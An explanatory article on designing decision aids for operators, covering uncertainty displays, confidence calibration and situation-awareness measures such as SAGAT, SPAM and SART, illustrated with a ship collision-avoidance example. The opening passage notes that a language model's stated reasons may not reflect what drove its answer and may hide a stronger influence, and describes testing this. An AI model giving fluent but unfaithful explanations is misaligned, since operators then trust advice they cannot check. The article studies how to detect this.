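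Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make the problem harder to notice. Such a model generates its stated reasons piece by piece, just as it generates its answer, and nothing in this process guarantees that the reasons describe the computation that led to the answer. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that text can influence the answer, but it can still omit a stronger influence. The reasons will usually be fluent and use the right professional terms, which can earn trust regardless of content. The experiments on decision trees and scripted reasons therefore do not show that a language model's explanations would help an operator in the same way.

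Designers can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. Suppose an aid built on a language model recommends a turn of 20 degrees "because the tanker is on the starboard side". The designer removes the tanker from the data and runs the aid again. If the aid still recommends the turn, the recommendation did not depend on the stated reason. If the recommendation disappears, the tanker mattered, though other things may have too. SAFE-AI puts this kind of what-if question at level 3, and designers can answer it without trusting the model's own account.

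An officer on watch has no time to run such tests, so the designer has to run many of them before the aid goes to sea. On the bridge, it is safer to show what the system can record or calculate without querying the model: which tracks the model received, how old they were, and how close the recommended course passes to every vessel on the radar.

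## How should the interface show uncertainty?

The closest approach on the officer's screen is an estimate, because it is calculated from tracks that may be out of date or slightly wrong. An officer who sees only "1.1 miles" can't tell whether the true distance might be 1.0 or 0.3. Adding "80 percent confident" beside the recommendation would help a little, but the officer still wouldn't know why it is uncertain or what to do about it.

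### Five kinds of uncertainty

The simplest kind of uncertainty comes from the data. Data may be missing, as when the aid receives no radar, or old, as when the tanker's last AIS message arrived three minutes ago. Sources can also conflict, for example if radar and AIS show the tanker at positions half a mile apart. The officer can often settle such doubts by looking out of the window or waiting for the next update.

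Complete and recent data still contain measurement error. If the tanker's measured course is off by a few degrees, the predicted passing distance will be wrong too. More radar readings reduce the error, and an officer who has no time to wait for them can allow for the error by turning further.

The officer may also be unsure what the situation is. A faint radar echo could be a small boat or a wave, and measuring its position more precisely may not show which it is.

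Even an officer who knows exactly what is happening now cannot be sure what will happen next, because the tanker's crew may decide to turn. *A Quantum Decision Approach for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) uses "strategic uncertainty" for uncertainty about what others will do and "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty that more information can reduce. At sea the two overlap, since the officer can call the tanker and ask what its crew intends to do.

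Finally, the aid may not work at all in the current conditions. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) notes that software for classifying military targets performs poorly in complex, changing surroundings that its training data did not capture. An officer who suspects that the collision-avoidance aid has a similar problem should work out the turn without it, because adjusting the recommended turn by a few degrees would not correct for a vessel the aid has not detected.

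Information about one kind of uncertainty does not replace information about another. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, contrast a message that fog will have an uncertain effect on a vehicle's speed with a statement of how likely the aid's advice is to be right. Operators learn what to check from the message about fog, but they learn how likely the advice is to be wrong only from the statement of confidence, which does not include the reason it might be wrong.

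### What the recommendation leaves out

Suppose there is no fishing boat, and the officer is busy for seven minutes before considering the recommended 20-degree turn. The turn would now take the cargo ship past the tanker at an estimated distance of 0.8 miles, and the officer's limit is still 0.5 miles. (All figures for the ship are invented.) Whether the turn is safe enough depends on the error in the estimate.

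If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones rare, the chance of passing too close depends on the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.3 miles, the officer's 0.5-mile limit is one standard deviation below the 0.8-mile estimate. About 16 percent of values in a normal distribution fall further below the average than that, so there is about a 16 percent chance that the ships will pass closer than the officer wants. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 miles, the limit is three standard deviations below the estimate and the chance is about 0.1 percent.

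In this encounter, an error of about ten degrees in the tanker's course would change the passing distance by 0.3 miles, and an error of three degrees would change it by 0.1. The recommendation looks the same on the screen in both cases, but the officer should respond differently. With the larger error, the officer would need an estimated passing distance of 1.2 miles to reduce the risk to 1 percent, which would take a turn of about 35 degrees. The calculation covers only measurement error, so if the tanker's crew are about to turn, the real risk could be much higher than calculated in either case.

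Even an aid that misses few dangers and rarely sounds in a safe encounter can give mostly false alerts when dangerous encounters are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 encounters with other vessels are dangerous, and that the aid sounds an alert in 90 percent of the dangerous encounters and 5 percent of the safe ones. It then gives 9 real alerts and about 50 false ones (5 percent of 990 is 49.5), so only about 15 percent of its alerts are real.

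An officer who hears the alert should still check the radar, because danger is now about 15 times as likely as before and checking takes little effort. But turning the ship at every alert would mean five or six unnecessary turns for each useful one. When no alert sounds, the chance of danger is about 1 in 940. If the interface shows only "turn 20 degrees to starboard", the officer does not know how much risk would remain after the turn or how often such advice is a false alarm.

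*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches while ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without an aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays. A likely reason is that a pilot who sees only a command has less to check it against.

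### Right on average, wrong in this case

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right. For example, nine in ten of the recommendations marked "90 percent" should be correct. Tatasciore and colleagues built a calibrated aid for an experiment. In every 100 trials, it was right in 45 of the 50 labelled "highly confident" (90 percent) and 30 of the 50 labelled "somewhat confident" (60 percent). Participants could not tell from the label alone which five of the "highly confident" recommendations were wrong.

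Some of these errors are chance, but an average can also hide a pattern. Suppose a collision-avoidance aid gives good advice in 900 of 1,000 encounters, or 90 percent. In 900 of the 1,000 encounters, every vessel nearby carries AIS, and the aid is right 855 times, or 95 percent. In the other 100, there is a small boat without AIS, and the aid is right only 45 times. Without radar, the aid cannot distinguish the two groups, so it displays 90 percent for both. An officer who can see fishing boats from the bridge can therefore judge how far to trust the advice better than someone relying on the displayed figure alone.

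A calibrated figure can also be useless. If the aid displayed 90 percent every time, it would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 encounters, but the officer would have no reason to check one recommendation more carefully than another. Calibration also holds only while conditions stay as they were when it was measured. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment had heard that their AI was 96 percent accurate, but that figure didn't help them once the AI began to fail.

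Designers of aids built on machine learning have to be careful about where a confidence figure comes from. A neural network that classifies images usually produces a score between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, but nobody should read that score as the probability of being right until they have compared it with results. The same applies when a language model writes "I am fairly sure". In either case, designers can group a large number of past cases by stated confidence and count how many were correct in each group. They should also do this separately for the conditions that matter, such as fog, crowded straits and waters full of small boats.

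### Calibrated trust

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* describes trust calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. People accept wrong advice when they trust a system too much and reject good advice when they trust it too little. For an operator making decisions one at a time, calibrated trust means relying on the aid only when it is likely to be right. The operator therefore needs to know more than the aid's overall reliability, because an open-sea crossing and a fishing ground call for different levels of trust.

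*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) is the best-known evidence that it helps to show operators how an aid's confidence changes. The study used a neural-network-based aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice in flight. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so bad advice can cause a stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also had a graph of its current confidence and how that had changed.

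The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. However, Tatasciore and colleagues point out that many of these pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. This rule can lead to worse decisions. If low-confidence advice is right 60 percent of the time and there are only two options, a pilot with no other evidence who always rejects it will be right only 40 percent of the time.

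In their own experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues found that confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or how usable students found the system. The 131 students each chose between two uninhabited vehicles for 200 missions. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent.

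The students rejected 74 percent of wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" and 64 percent of those labelled "highly confident". But they also accepted fewer correct recommendations with the lower label, 87 percent compared with 91 percent. The lower label made them less willing to agree with the software but no better at telling good advice from bad.

One reason may be that the labels had little to add. In practice trials without the software, the students in this group chose correctly 82 percent of the time. Following every "highly confident" recommendation and making all the other choices alone would have raised that to about 86 percent. They actually scored between 83 and 87 percent, depending on how much of the software's reasoning the screen showed. The students could also check every recommendation against figures on the screen, whereas a pilot cannot easily inspect the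 ice on the tail. If this explains the difference between the two experiments, confidence information is most useful when the operator cannot check the advice well in the time available.

Designers can't reliably tell whether people's trust in an aid is calibrated by asking how much they trust it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people identify colours with an aid whose reliability either rose from 50 to 100 percent or fell from 100 to 50. People depended on the aid more when it was more reliable, but the trust they reported did not differ between the two groups.

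### Which percentage?

An aid's accuracy can be correctly reported with several different figures, some more useful than others. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) asked 60 students to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick while searching drone photographs for a person. They could see only one task at a time. A detector announced "Danger" when it registered a person and otherwise stayed silent.

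Each student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. Du and colleagues gave one group the detector's overall accuracy and a second group its predictive values, which are the proportions of alerts and of silences that are correct. The third group got its detection rates, which are the proportion of threats that set it off and the proportion of safe trials in which it stays silent. These were the figures for the less reliable detector:

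| Information | How it was calculated | Figure | Silences that students accepted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37 of 50 trials correct | 74% | 47% |
| Predictive values | 13 of 24 alerts real, 24 of 26 silences correct | 54% and 92% | 84% |
| Detection rates | 13 of 15 threats detected, silent in 24 of 35 safe trials | 87% and 69% | 38% |

When the more reliable detector was silent, the three groups of students accepted its silence 80, 91 and 60 percent of the time. The students shown detection rates, who accepted its silence least often, checked the photographs more than they needed to. As a result, they were worse at keeping the circle on target and had the lowest combined scores. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how accurately they detected threats. Better information about the detector improved students' performance on the tracking task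 by showing them when they didn't need to check the photographs.

The detection rates are hard to use because the operator has to combine them with the frequency of threats, as in the ship calculation. Du and colleagues give an almost identical example, in which an airport scanner recognises 95 percent of threats and correctly passes 95 percent of harmless bags. If 1 bag in 100 contains a threat, only 16 percent of its alarms are real. They conclude that an officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm, if the consequences of a missed threat are ignored, but the officer doesn't know which 16. If nothing else distinguishes the alarms, the officer should check either all of the bags or none, and at an airport checking is clearly worth the effort.

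Students who knew the overall accuracy scored nearly as well as those who knew the predictive values, but threats were common in the study, appearing in 30 percent of trials. Overall accuracy is misleading when danger is rare. The ship's aid is right in about 95 percent of encounters, but a broken aid that never sounded an alert would be right in 99 percent.

Predictive values also have a weakness, because they change with how common dangerous encounters are. If 100 of every 1,000 encounters in a crowded strait are dangerous and the aid's detection rates stay the same, 90 alerts are real and 45 are false. Two-thirds of alerts are then real instead of 15 percent, so the ship's interface would need different figures for the strait and the open sea.

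### Numbers, ranges, icons, alerts and words

Once designers know what to show, they still have to choose its form. For the cargo ship, the options might look like this:

| Form | On the ship | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "16% chance of passing within 0.5 miles" | Looks more exact than the data behind it |
| Range | A bar from 0.2 to 1.4 miles, with the limit marked | People misread what the ends mean |
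| Degraded icon | A blurred symbol for the tanker | Makes the tanker harder to see |
| Graded alert | "Caution" or "Warning" | The officer may ignore the lower grade |
| Words | "Collision unlikely" | Means different things to different people |

People, especially those who are not comfortable with numbers, tend to understand a count such as "1 in 10" better than a percentage, according to research reviewed by Gardony and colleagues. But a clearer number does not guarantee a better decision. In studies by Bartlett and McCarley, described by Tatasciore and colleagues, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid. The aid expressed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used it.

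A range suits the passing distance because the officer can see whether it crosses the limit. However, Gardony and colleagues note that even experts often misunderstand error bars. People do better with hypothetical outcome plots, animations that show one possible outcome after another. On the chart, the tanker could appear briefly at each of several positions it might reach. This would show the uncertainty vividly, but the constant movement would also draw the officer's eye when nothing important had changed.

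People who rated ways of drawing uncertainty found fuzziness the most intuitive. In a study of combat identification that Du and colleagues review, people relied on an aid more appropriately when the likelihood display was integrated rather than separate, and when it was a random mesh rather than a pie chart. However, blurring an icon can mislead operators at sea, because a blurred tanker looks less important even though its uncertain position is a reason to watch it more closely. Showing the uncertainty as a ring around a sharp symbol would avoid this.

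Graded alerts separate likely dangers from unlikely ones, and studies have generally found that people respond better to them than to a single alarm. Suppose the ship's 58 or so alerts come in two grades. "Warning" covers 7 real dangers and 7 false alarms, while "caution" covers 2 more real dangers and about 42 false alarms. Half the warnings are real, so the officer has good reason to respond to each one immediately. But fewer than 5 percent of the cautions are real, and an officer who learns to ignore them will miss 2 of the 10 dangers.

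Words are easy to read, but the operator may not know where "somewhat confident" ends and "highly confident" begins. Tatasciore and colleagues dealt with this by teaching students the percentage behind each label. Words are better than percentages for describing missing data, such as "AIS only, no radar".

Gardony and colleagues compared two of these forms in a test with 36 American soldiers and analysed the data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards the soldier, who had to decide from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. In one condition, a plain box surrounded the figure. In the others, the box also had a bar or a row of ten dots above it that filled up as the software's estimate moved from "friendly" towards "enemy". The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

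Neither the bar nor the dots clearly reduced errors overall, but both changed how soldiers judged distant figures in unmistakable camouflage. With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, and an estimated 18 percent of their "enemy" calls were wrong, against 38 percent of their "friendly" calls. This caution largely disappeared with the dots, when an estimated 33 percent of "enemy" calls and 37 percent of "friendly" calls were wrong. It also disappeared with the bar. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the software when the target was hard to see. If so, the trust was misplaced, because a wrong "enemy" call can lead to the shooting of a friendly soldier.

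### Do such displays slow people down, or do people ignore them?

Showing uncertainty can slow operators down, but it doesn't always. Stowers and colleagues found slower responses when the screen also showed uncertainty. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, however, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average with or without confidence labels. The students in that experiment spent longer on recommendations with the lower label than on those with the higher one. If there is time, designers should want operators to slow down when the advice is more likely to be wrong. When operators have only seconds to act, designers should instead allow for the uncertainty when they decide what sets off the alarm.

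Operators may also overlook uncertainty if they have to look for it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing the uncertainty in a military system's identification of targets on a map. One displayed the probability on a label beside each target. The other showed a dot, and users had to hold the pointer over it to read the probability. When the researchers paused the simulation to test what users knew, those with labels had better awareness. The sample was small, but the result supports keeping uncertainty in view when it could change the decision. The result might differ if the map had labels on hundreds of targets.

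*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out that constantly watching confidence information can add to workload. The interface could instead show this information only when the operator seems to trust the aid too much or too little. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* cites work by Okamura and Yamada suggesting that this may be more effective than a continuous display. But the software has to infer trust from what the operator does, and it can be wrong. An officer who accepts ten recommendations in a row may be trusting the aid blindly or may have checked each one on the radar.

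For the cargo ship, a simpler rule would be to always show the range of passing distances, but make it prominent only when it crosses the limit. The officer could then ignore a harmless error of 0.1 miles, but would notice when the error was large enough to justify a wider turn. If the aid has lost data it needs, the interface should withdraw the recommendation, state which data are missing, and leave the officer with the chart and radar. Showing lower confidence is not enough in that case, because nobody can say how wrong the advice might be.

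## How is awareness measured, and do designs built from requirements improve it?

Designers can use the list of requirements to test an interface. They turn the requirements into questions and have operators answer them in a simulator to find out how much the operators know. Some researchers instead ask operators to rate their own awareness, which is quicker but often gives a different result.

### From a requirement to a question

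Suppose the designers of the ship's screen want to test it. They put officers in a bridge simulator with the tanker, the fishing boat and an aid that receives no radar data, then stop the simulation just after the aid recommends its 20-degree turn. They might ask one question for each level of awareness:

| Level | Requirement | Question | Correct answer | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position of each vessel nearby | How far away is the tanker? | 5.7 miles | 5.2 to 6.2 miles |
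| 2 | Whether the aid has all the relevant traffic | Which vessels does the advice leave out? | The fishing boat | Only the fishing boat |
| 3 | Time left for a safe manoeuvre | For how many more minutes would this turn keep you half a mile from the tanker? | About 12 | 9 to 12 |

The simulator's records supply the correct answers, but the designers have to choose the tolerances based on how much error the decision allows. The two ships are closing at about 17 knots, so an error of half a mile in the tanker's distance changes the time of closest approach by less than two minutes. For the time remaining, the tolerance should be stricter for overestimates, because an officer who thinks there are 15 minutes left may turn too late, while one who thinks there are nine will turn a little early.

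The wording of questions also matters. Asking officers "Does the advice leave out any vessels?" would hint that something was missing, and those who guessed would be right half the time.

### SAGAT, SPAM and SART

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised in the 1980s, works like the test above. The experimenter freezes the simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blanks the displays, asks questions and then resumes the task. The score is the proportion of correct answers, often calculated separately for each level.

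Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used a version of this method (this Endsley is Tristan, not Mica). Their 31 participants spent 24 minutes on a simplified flying task that included managing fuel. The researchers paused the task every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, 12 times in all. At each pause they asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91 written from a goal-directed task analysis. At level 1, participants might have to say whether a certain pump was on. At level 2, they might have to say whether the fuel in a tank was rising, which depends on all the pumps connected to it, and at level 3, whether the tank would go outside its limits in the next 30 seconds.

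The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) for air traffic control. It leaves the displays on during questioning. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and answers while continuing to work, and the researcher times the answer. Operators may look up the answer, so those who already know it, or know where to find it, respond faster. A controller who can't recite an aircraft's height but knows exactly where to look would do badly on SAGAT but well on SPAM. The delay before accepting the question roughly indicates how busy the operator is.

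With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators fill in ten scales after the task, usually from 1 to 7. Three scales cover the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four cover the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare mental capacity, and three cover understanding, including how good the information was and how familiar the situation felt. The researcher adds up each group and calculates:

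SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

An officer whose SART ratings total 15 for understanding, 9 for demand and 20 for supply scores 26. If the officer then enters a crowded strait and the demand total rises to 15, the score drops to 20, even if the officer understands the traffic just as well. SART therefore partly measures how hard the work is. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of ratings by licensed control room operators in which the demand and supply scales grouped with workload measures, while understanding did not.

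A more basic weakness of self-ratings is that people can't take account of what they don't know. An officer who never noticed the fishing boat has no reason to give a low rating. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of the two kinds of measure is titled *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, and Wang and colleagues describe a direct comparison in which SART scores were more closely related to operators' confidence than to the accuracy of their knowledge. Confidence is still worth measuring because it affects whether an operator acts or checks again. But to find out whether officers noticed the boat, a designer has to ask them about it rather than have them rate their own awareness.

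### Does stopping the task spoil the measurement?

Critics of SAGAT object that freezing a task disturbs it, because operators get a rest, lose their rhythm and learn from the first set of questions what to look out for. Endsley answered with simulator experiments in which up to three stops of up to two minutes each had no significant effect on how well fighter pilots fought.

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, concluded that the evidence did not support the worry that SAGAT is disruptive, and that SPAM was more intrusive because it gives busy operators something extra to do. The review also found that SAGAT was better at detecting differences, for example between two displays, and that the two methods predicted performance about equally well.

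Endsley was judging her own method against a rival, so how she did it matters. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues criticize her review, which was then online but not yet in print. They point out that she counted a non-significant result as evidence that freezing has no effect. In a small experiment, a real disturbance could easily fail to reach significance. They add that her scores for detecting differences gave a paper full credit if a single result was significant, however many others were not.

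These are good reasons to doubt the size of SAGAT's advantage, but other reviewers also favour it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a synthesis of 14 systematic reviews covering 38 measurement tools, found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for the others, but also concerns about its practicality. Researchers who worry that the stops affect performance in their own experiment can run some trials without them and compare the results.

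The second objection is that SAGAT tests memory, so it can miss a reading that an operator noticed, used and forgot before the question came. Endsley replied that pilots in her simulator could still report the situation five or six minutes after a freeze, which suggests that experienced people hold such knowledge in more than short-term memory. This answers the objection better for experts and important facts than for novices and details. Smith and colleagues limited the quiz to six questions per level because they thought a longer one would make the answers depend more on long-term memory.

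The objection is strongest when a display is meant to save people from remembering. With the screen blanked, an officer who relies on the Navy's track profile might not recall whether an aircraft had been climbing, and the display would score poorly on SAGAT even though it worked as intended. SPAM would be fairer here, although a slow answer can mean that the officer is busy rather than poorly informed.

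### How well does awareness predict performance?

The National Academies report cites 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, all from Endsley's 2021 review. Bakdash and colleagues reexamined the papers in that review. The typical paper tested 24 people and reported three correlations between awareness and performance. Endsley counted a paper as fully predictive if at least one of its correlations was positive and significant.

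They calculated that if the true correlation is 0.29, a test on 24 people has only a 41 percent chance of detecting it. But if a paper reports three such independent tests, the chance that at least one detects the correlation is 1 − 0.59³, or about 80 percent. Most papers would therefore get full marks even if the relationship were modest.

Endsley also averaged only the significant correlations, which gave 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the overall average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and SAGAT's average fell further than SPAM's. A correlation of 0.46 would mean that awareness accounts for about 21 percent of the variation in performance, whereas 0.29 means about 8 percent. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers tested another 139 relationships without giving the figures, typically because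 they were not significant.

The critics did not run a new literature search, but a later review, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reached a similar result without relying on Endsley's selection of studies. It pooled 265 effects from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance.

Endsley's model suggests that awareness and performance should correlate only modestly, since people who understand a situation can still choose badly or lack the means to act. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* describes one of her studies, in which pilots had better situation awareness in a new fighter aircraft but did not fight as well as that should have allowed. They had not yet adapted their tactics to what they could now see.

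The larger problem for a designer is that these correlations compare different officers. Skilled officers probably both know more about the traffic and steer better, so the correlations don't show how much an average officer would improve if a new screen gave them more information.

### Reading awareness from the body

Researchers cannot pause a real ship to question its officer, so they have tried to infer awareness from physiological measurements. Smith and colleagues tried this in an experiment whose participants wore sensors for the brain's electrical activity, blood flow at the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The researchers fitted statistical models to four-fifths of the data and used them to predict the SAGAT-style scores in the remaining fifth.

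They judged the predictions by Q², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. Q² was 0.14 for level 1, 0 for level 2, 0.26 for level 3 and 0.36 for the total score. When they made a separate prediction from each of the six sensors and combined them, level 2 rose to 0.29 and the total to 0.41. Using only brain activity and eye movements, they reached 0.48 for the total. They also trained 50 models on randomly shuffled scores. None did as well as the model trained on the real scores, so the signals do carry some information about awareness.

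Two features of the analysis probably make the models' predictions look better than they are. Each participant's data appeared in both the training and the test portions, so the models could have learned something about the individuals. The scores were also running averages over three trials, so neighbouring scores shared two trials, and a model could have trained on one and been tested on the other. Shuffling the scores breaks both links, so the comparison with shuffled models doesn't rule out either effect. Predictions might be considerably worse for operators whose data weren't used in training.

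Smith and colleagues say that the models may not yet be accurate enough to use during real work. A more accurate model might show that an officer's awareness had dropped, but it still could not show designers what the officer had missed, such as a fishing boat.

### What a low score tells the designer

Smith and colleagues hope that displays will one day adapt to the operator by adding alerts when perception is poor, combining information when comprehension is poor, and adding predictions when projection is poor. A designer can make the same corrections between versions of an interface.

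Suppose 20 officers take the test on the ship's screen. Eighteen know how far away the tanker is, but only eight can say that the advice leaves out the fishing boat, and only nine know how long they have to turn. Not knowing how long they have is a level 3 problem, and a countdown in minutes might solve it. If the screen already has a countdown, it is in the wrong place or officers don't understand what it counts down to.

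The question about the fishing boat tests level 2, but the designer should first find out whether the other 12 officers saw the boat, perhaps by asking them to mark every vessel on a blank chart. If ten of them leave it off, the fault is at level 1 and the boat's symbol needs to be easier to see. If they mark it correctly, they saw the boat but didn't connect it with the advice. A brighter symbol would then help little, and a line from the boat to the recommended course, labelled "not included in this advice", might help more.

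Wrong answers sometimes point to a fault in the requirement. Suppose most officers misjudge the distance to a tanker but still avoid the ship comfortably, and those who know the distance do no better. They may be judging the encounter by the minutes left until the ships meet. In that case, the analyst should correct the list of requirements before the designer enlarges a distance reading that the officers don't use. It is more worrying if officers answer every question correctly and still turn towards danger. They may have made a poor decision with good information, or the list may lack something they needed. The researcher has to ask them why they turned to find out which.

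This kind of diagnosis depends on assigning each question to the right level, which is as hard as sorting the requirements. Smith and colleagues put "Will a comm session begin within the next 30 seconds?" at level 2, although it is about the future. A panel in their task listed upcoming radio messages, so participants could have read the answer off the screen. A low score on such a question would not clearly indicate any one remedy. The designer would learn more from the wrong answers than from the average score for the level.

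### One cycle from start to finish

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* describes the development of one interface, from requirements to user test. The operator's task was to help 20 simulated robots find a target, such as the source of a chemical leak. Each robot sensed a signal that weakened with the square of its distance from the target, and the swarm moved towards the stronger signal by itself. The robots could not detect certain hazards that would disable them. The operator received messages about these hazards and had five minutes to guide the swarm from a tablet.

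The researchers began with a goal-directed task analysis with two main goals: getting the robots to the target in time and keeping them from damage. They listed 25 requirements under these goals, from the positions of the working robots (level 1) to the number that would be disabled in the next few seconds (level 3). They then sorted the requirements into six groups, such as the location of the robots and the target, the robots' movement, and hazards.

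The researchers then based the SAGAT questions on the requirements. They paused each five-minute task twice and asked 14 questions each time. Participants chose from several answers or marked squares on a blank grid, and could say "I don't know" instead of guessing. They filled in the SART scales at the end of each task.

The researchers designed the interface by applying ten principles to the six groups of information. One principle was to reduce what the user has to remember. On the finished screen, operators tapped map squares to mark hazards, which stayed marked in red, and swiped to push nearby robots in a chosen direction. A timer showed how long they had left.

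Thirty-one people then tried it. They faced three kinds of hazard (scattered, moving and spreading) and did each task twice. The researchers measured performance mainly by how far the centre of the group of working robots was from the target at the end:

| Hazard | First attempt (median) | Second attempt (median) | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 7.8 m | 2.5 m | Yes, better |
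| Moving | 2.4 m | 9.5 m | Yes, worse |
| Spreading | 18.3 m | 11.9 m | No |

The researchers concluded that people could learn to use the interface. The result for scattered hazards supports this, but people did much worse with moving hazards on their second attempt. Overall SAGAT scores did not change significantly between attempts.

On the second attempt, people with higher SAGAT scores got the robots closer to the target (the correlation between score and distance was −0.61). The correlation was moderate for perception (−0.64) and projection (−0.60) and weak for comprehension (−0.32). The researchers recommended improving how the interface supports perception and projection, especially how it shows the locations of the robots and target.

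The recommendation is sensible, but −0.61 probably overstates the relationship. The researchers focused on the second attempt partly because it produced more significant correlations. They also chose this performance measure because it correlated with awareness, then cited the correlation as evidence that awareness matters for performance. This has the same flaw as averaging only the significant results. The measure also ignores robots disabled by hazards, so a person could lose half the swarm and still score well. Limiting damage was one of the two main goals, and the researchers reported damage in a separate paper.

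Self-rated awareness did not correlate significantly with performance. The study reports its correlation with SAGAT scores as −0.51, which would mean that people with higher scores tended to rate their awareness lower. But the text describes the relationship as positive, so either the minus sign or the description is wrong.

The study identifies the information that a second version should present better, but the researchers did not build and test that version, so they could not tell whether they had diagnosed the problem correctly. They also tested only one interface, so they could not tell whether the requirements analysis had made it better than a design produced without one.

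### Comparing whole interfaces

In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*, Burns, Skraaning, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) compared traditional displays, more advanced user-centred displays and ecological displays by having licensed operators use them in a full-scale simulator. Only some of the scenarios had a written procedure to follow.

The ecological displays improved awareness on two separate measures when operators had no procedure to follow, mainly while they were still detecting the problem. The displays had no consistent advantage otherwise. This situation is close to the one Vicente and Rasmussen designed such displays for, since a plant is least likely to have a procedure for an unforeseen event. A test using only familiar faults could therefore miss the benefit. Burns and colleagues did not set out to compare ecological design with SA-oriented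 design, so their results don't show which is better.

Other experiments add a feature to an existing interface. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a display that reacts to where the operator is looking. Twenty-five participants, most of them students with military training, protected a convoy using three drones. An eye tracker followed their gaze over the main map. When something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, the display showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a box only if the participant had not looked at the relevant area within three seconds.

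Each participant did one mission with these cues and one without. The score for each mission combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Scores were significantly higher with the cues, but only among participants who had them in their second mission. Those who had them in the first did about equally well in both.

Practice is a likely reason. The cues may improve scores by about as much as one mission's practice does, in which case the two benefits add up for people who get the cues second and cancel out for people who get them first. Jei and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people need some experience of the task before they can use the cues. A larger experiment in which each person uses only one version could distinguish these explanations.

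Whether the cues worked by improving awareness is less clear, because the researchers did not measure awareness. They report that 88 percent of participants did not notice the cues, and that participants were not significantly quicker to make their first decision after an interruption. A few participants said in interviews that the messages made them more alert or helped them reassign drones in time. SAGAT questions about which drones were lost, and where, would have provided better evidence.

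Wang and colleagues did measure awareness, but only by self-rating. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a drone as up to three other vehicles closed in on them. They used screens, a vest that vibrated at a point corresponding to each vehicle's position, or both. In the drone task, average SART scores were 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, with or without the screens. For the car, they were 21.3 with screens, 23.7 with the vest and 25.5 with both. Workload did not differ significantly between the three setups.

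People rated their awareness higher with the vest alone, when they could see nothing, than with four camera views. This may be justified, because the vest signalled each approaching vehicle in turn, whereas viewers had to find the vehicles on the screens. But people may also have felt well informed simply because the vest gave them a few clear signals. Some may have mistaken a vibration on the chest for one on the abdomen, and so placed a drone below them when it was above.

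After each trial, participants told the experimenter how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. Wang and colleagues could have scored these answers as a direct test of level 1 awareness, but they analysed the ratings of awareness and workload instead. The results also support the criticism of SART, because in all six conditions people who rated demand higher also tended to report more workload, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90.

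### With and without the analysis

None of these experiments tests whether a requirements analysis leads to a better interface. To find out, researchers would need to have the same system designed with and without one. For the ship, they could give several design teams the same aid, data, budget and deadline. Half the teams would carry out a goal-directed task analysis. The others would spend the same time with the same number of officers trying out early versions of the screen, so that contact with officers alone couldn't explain any advantage. Each method would need more than one team, because a single team might do better just by having a more talented designer.

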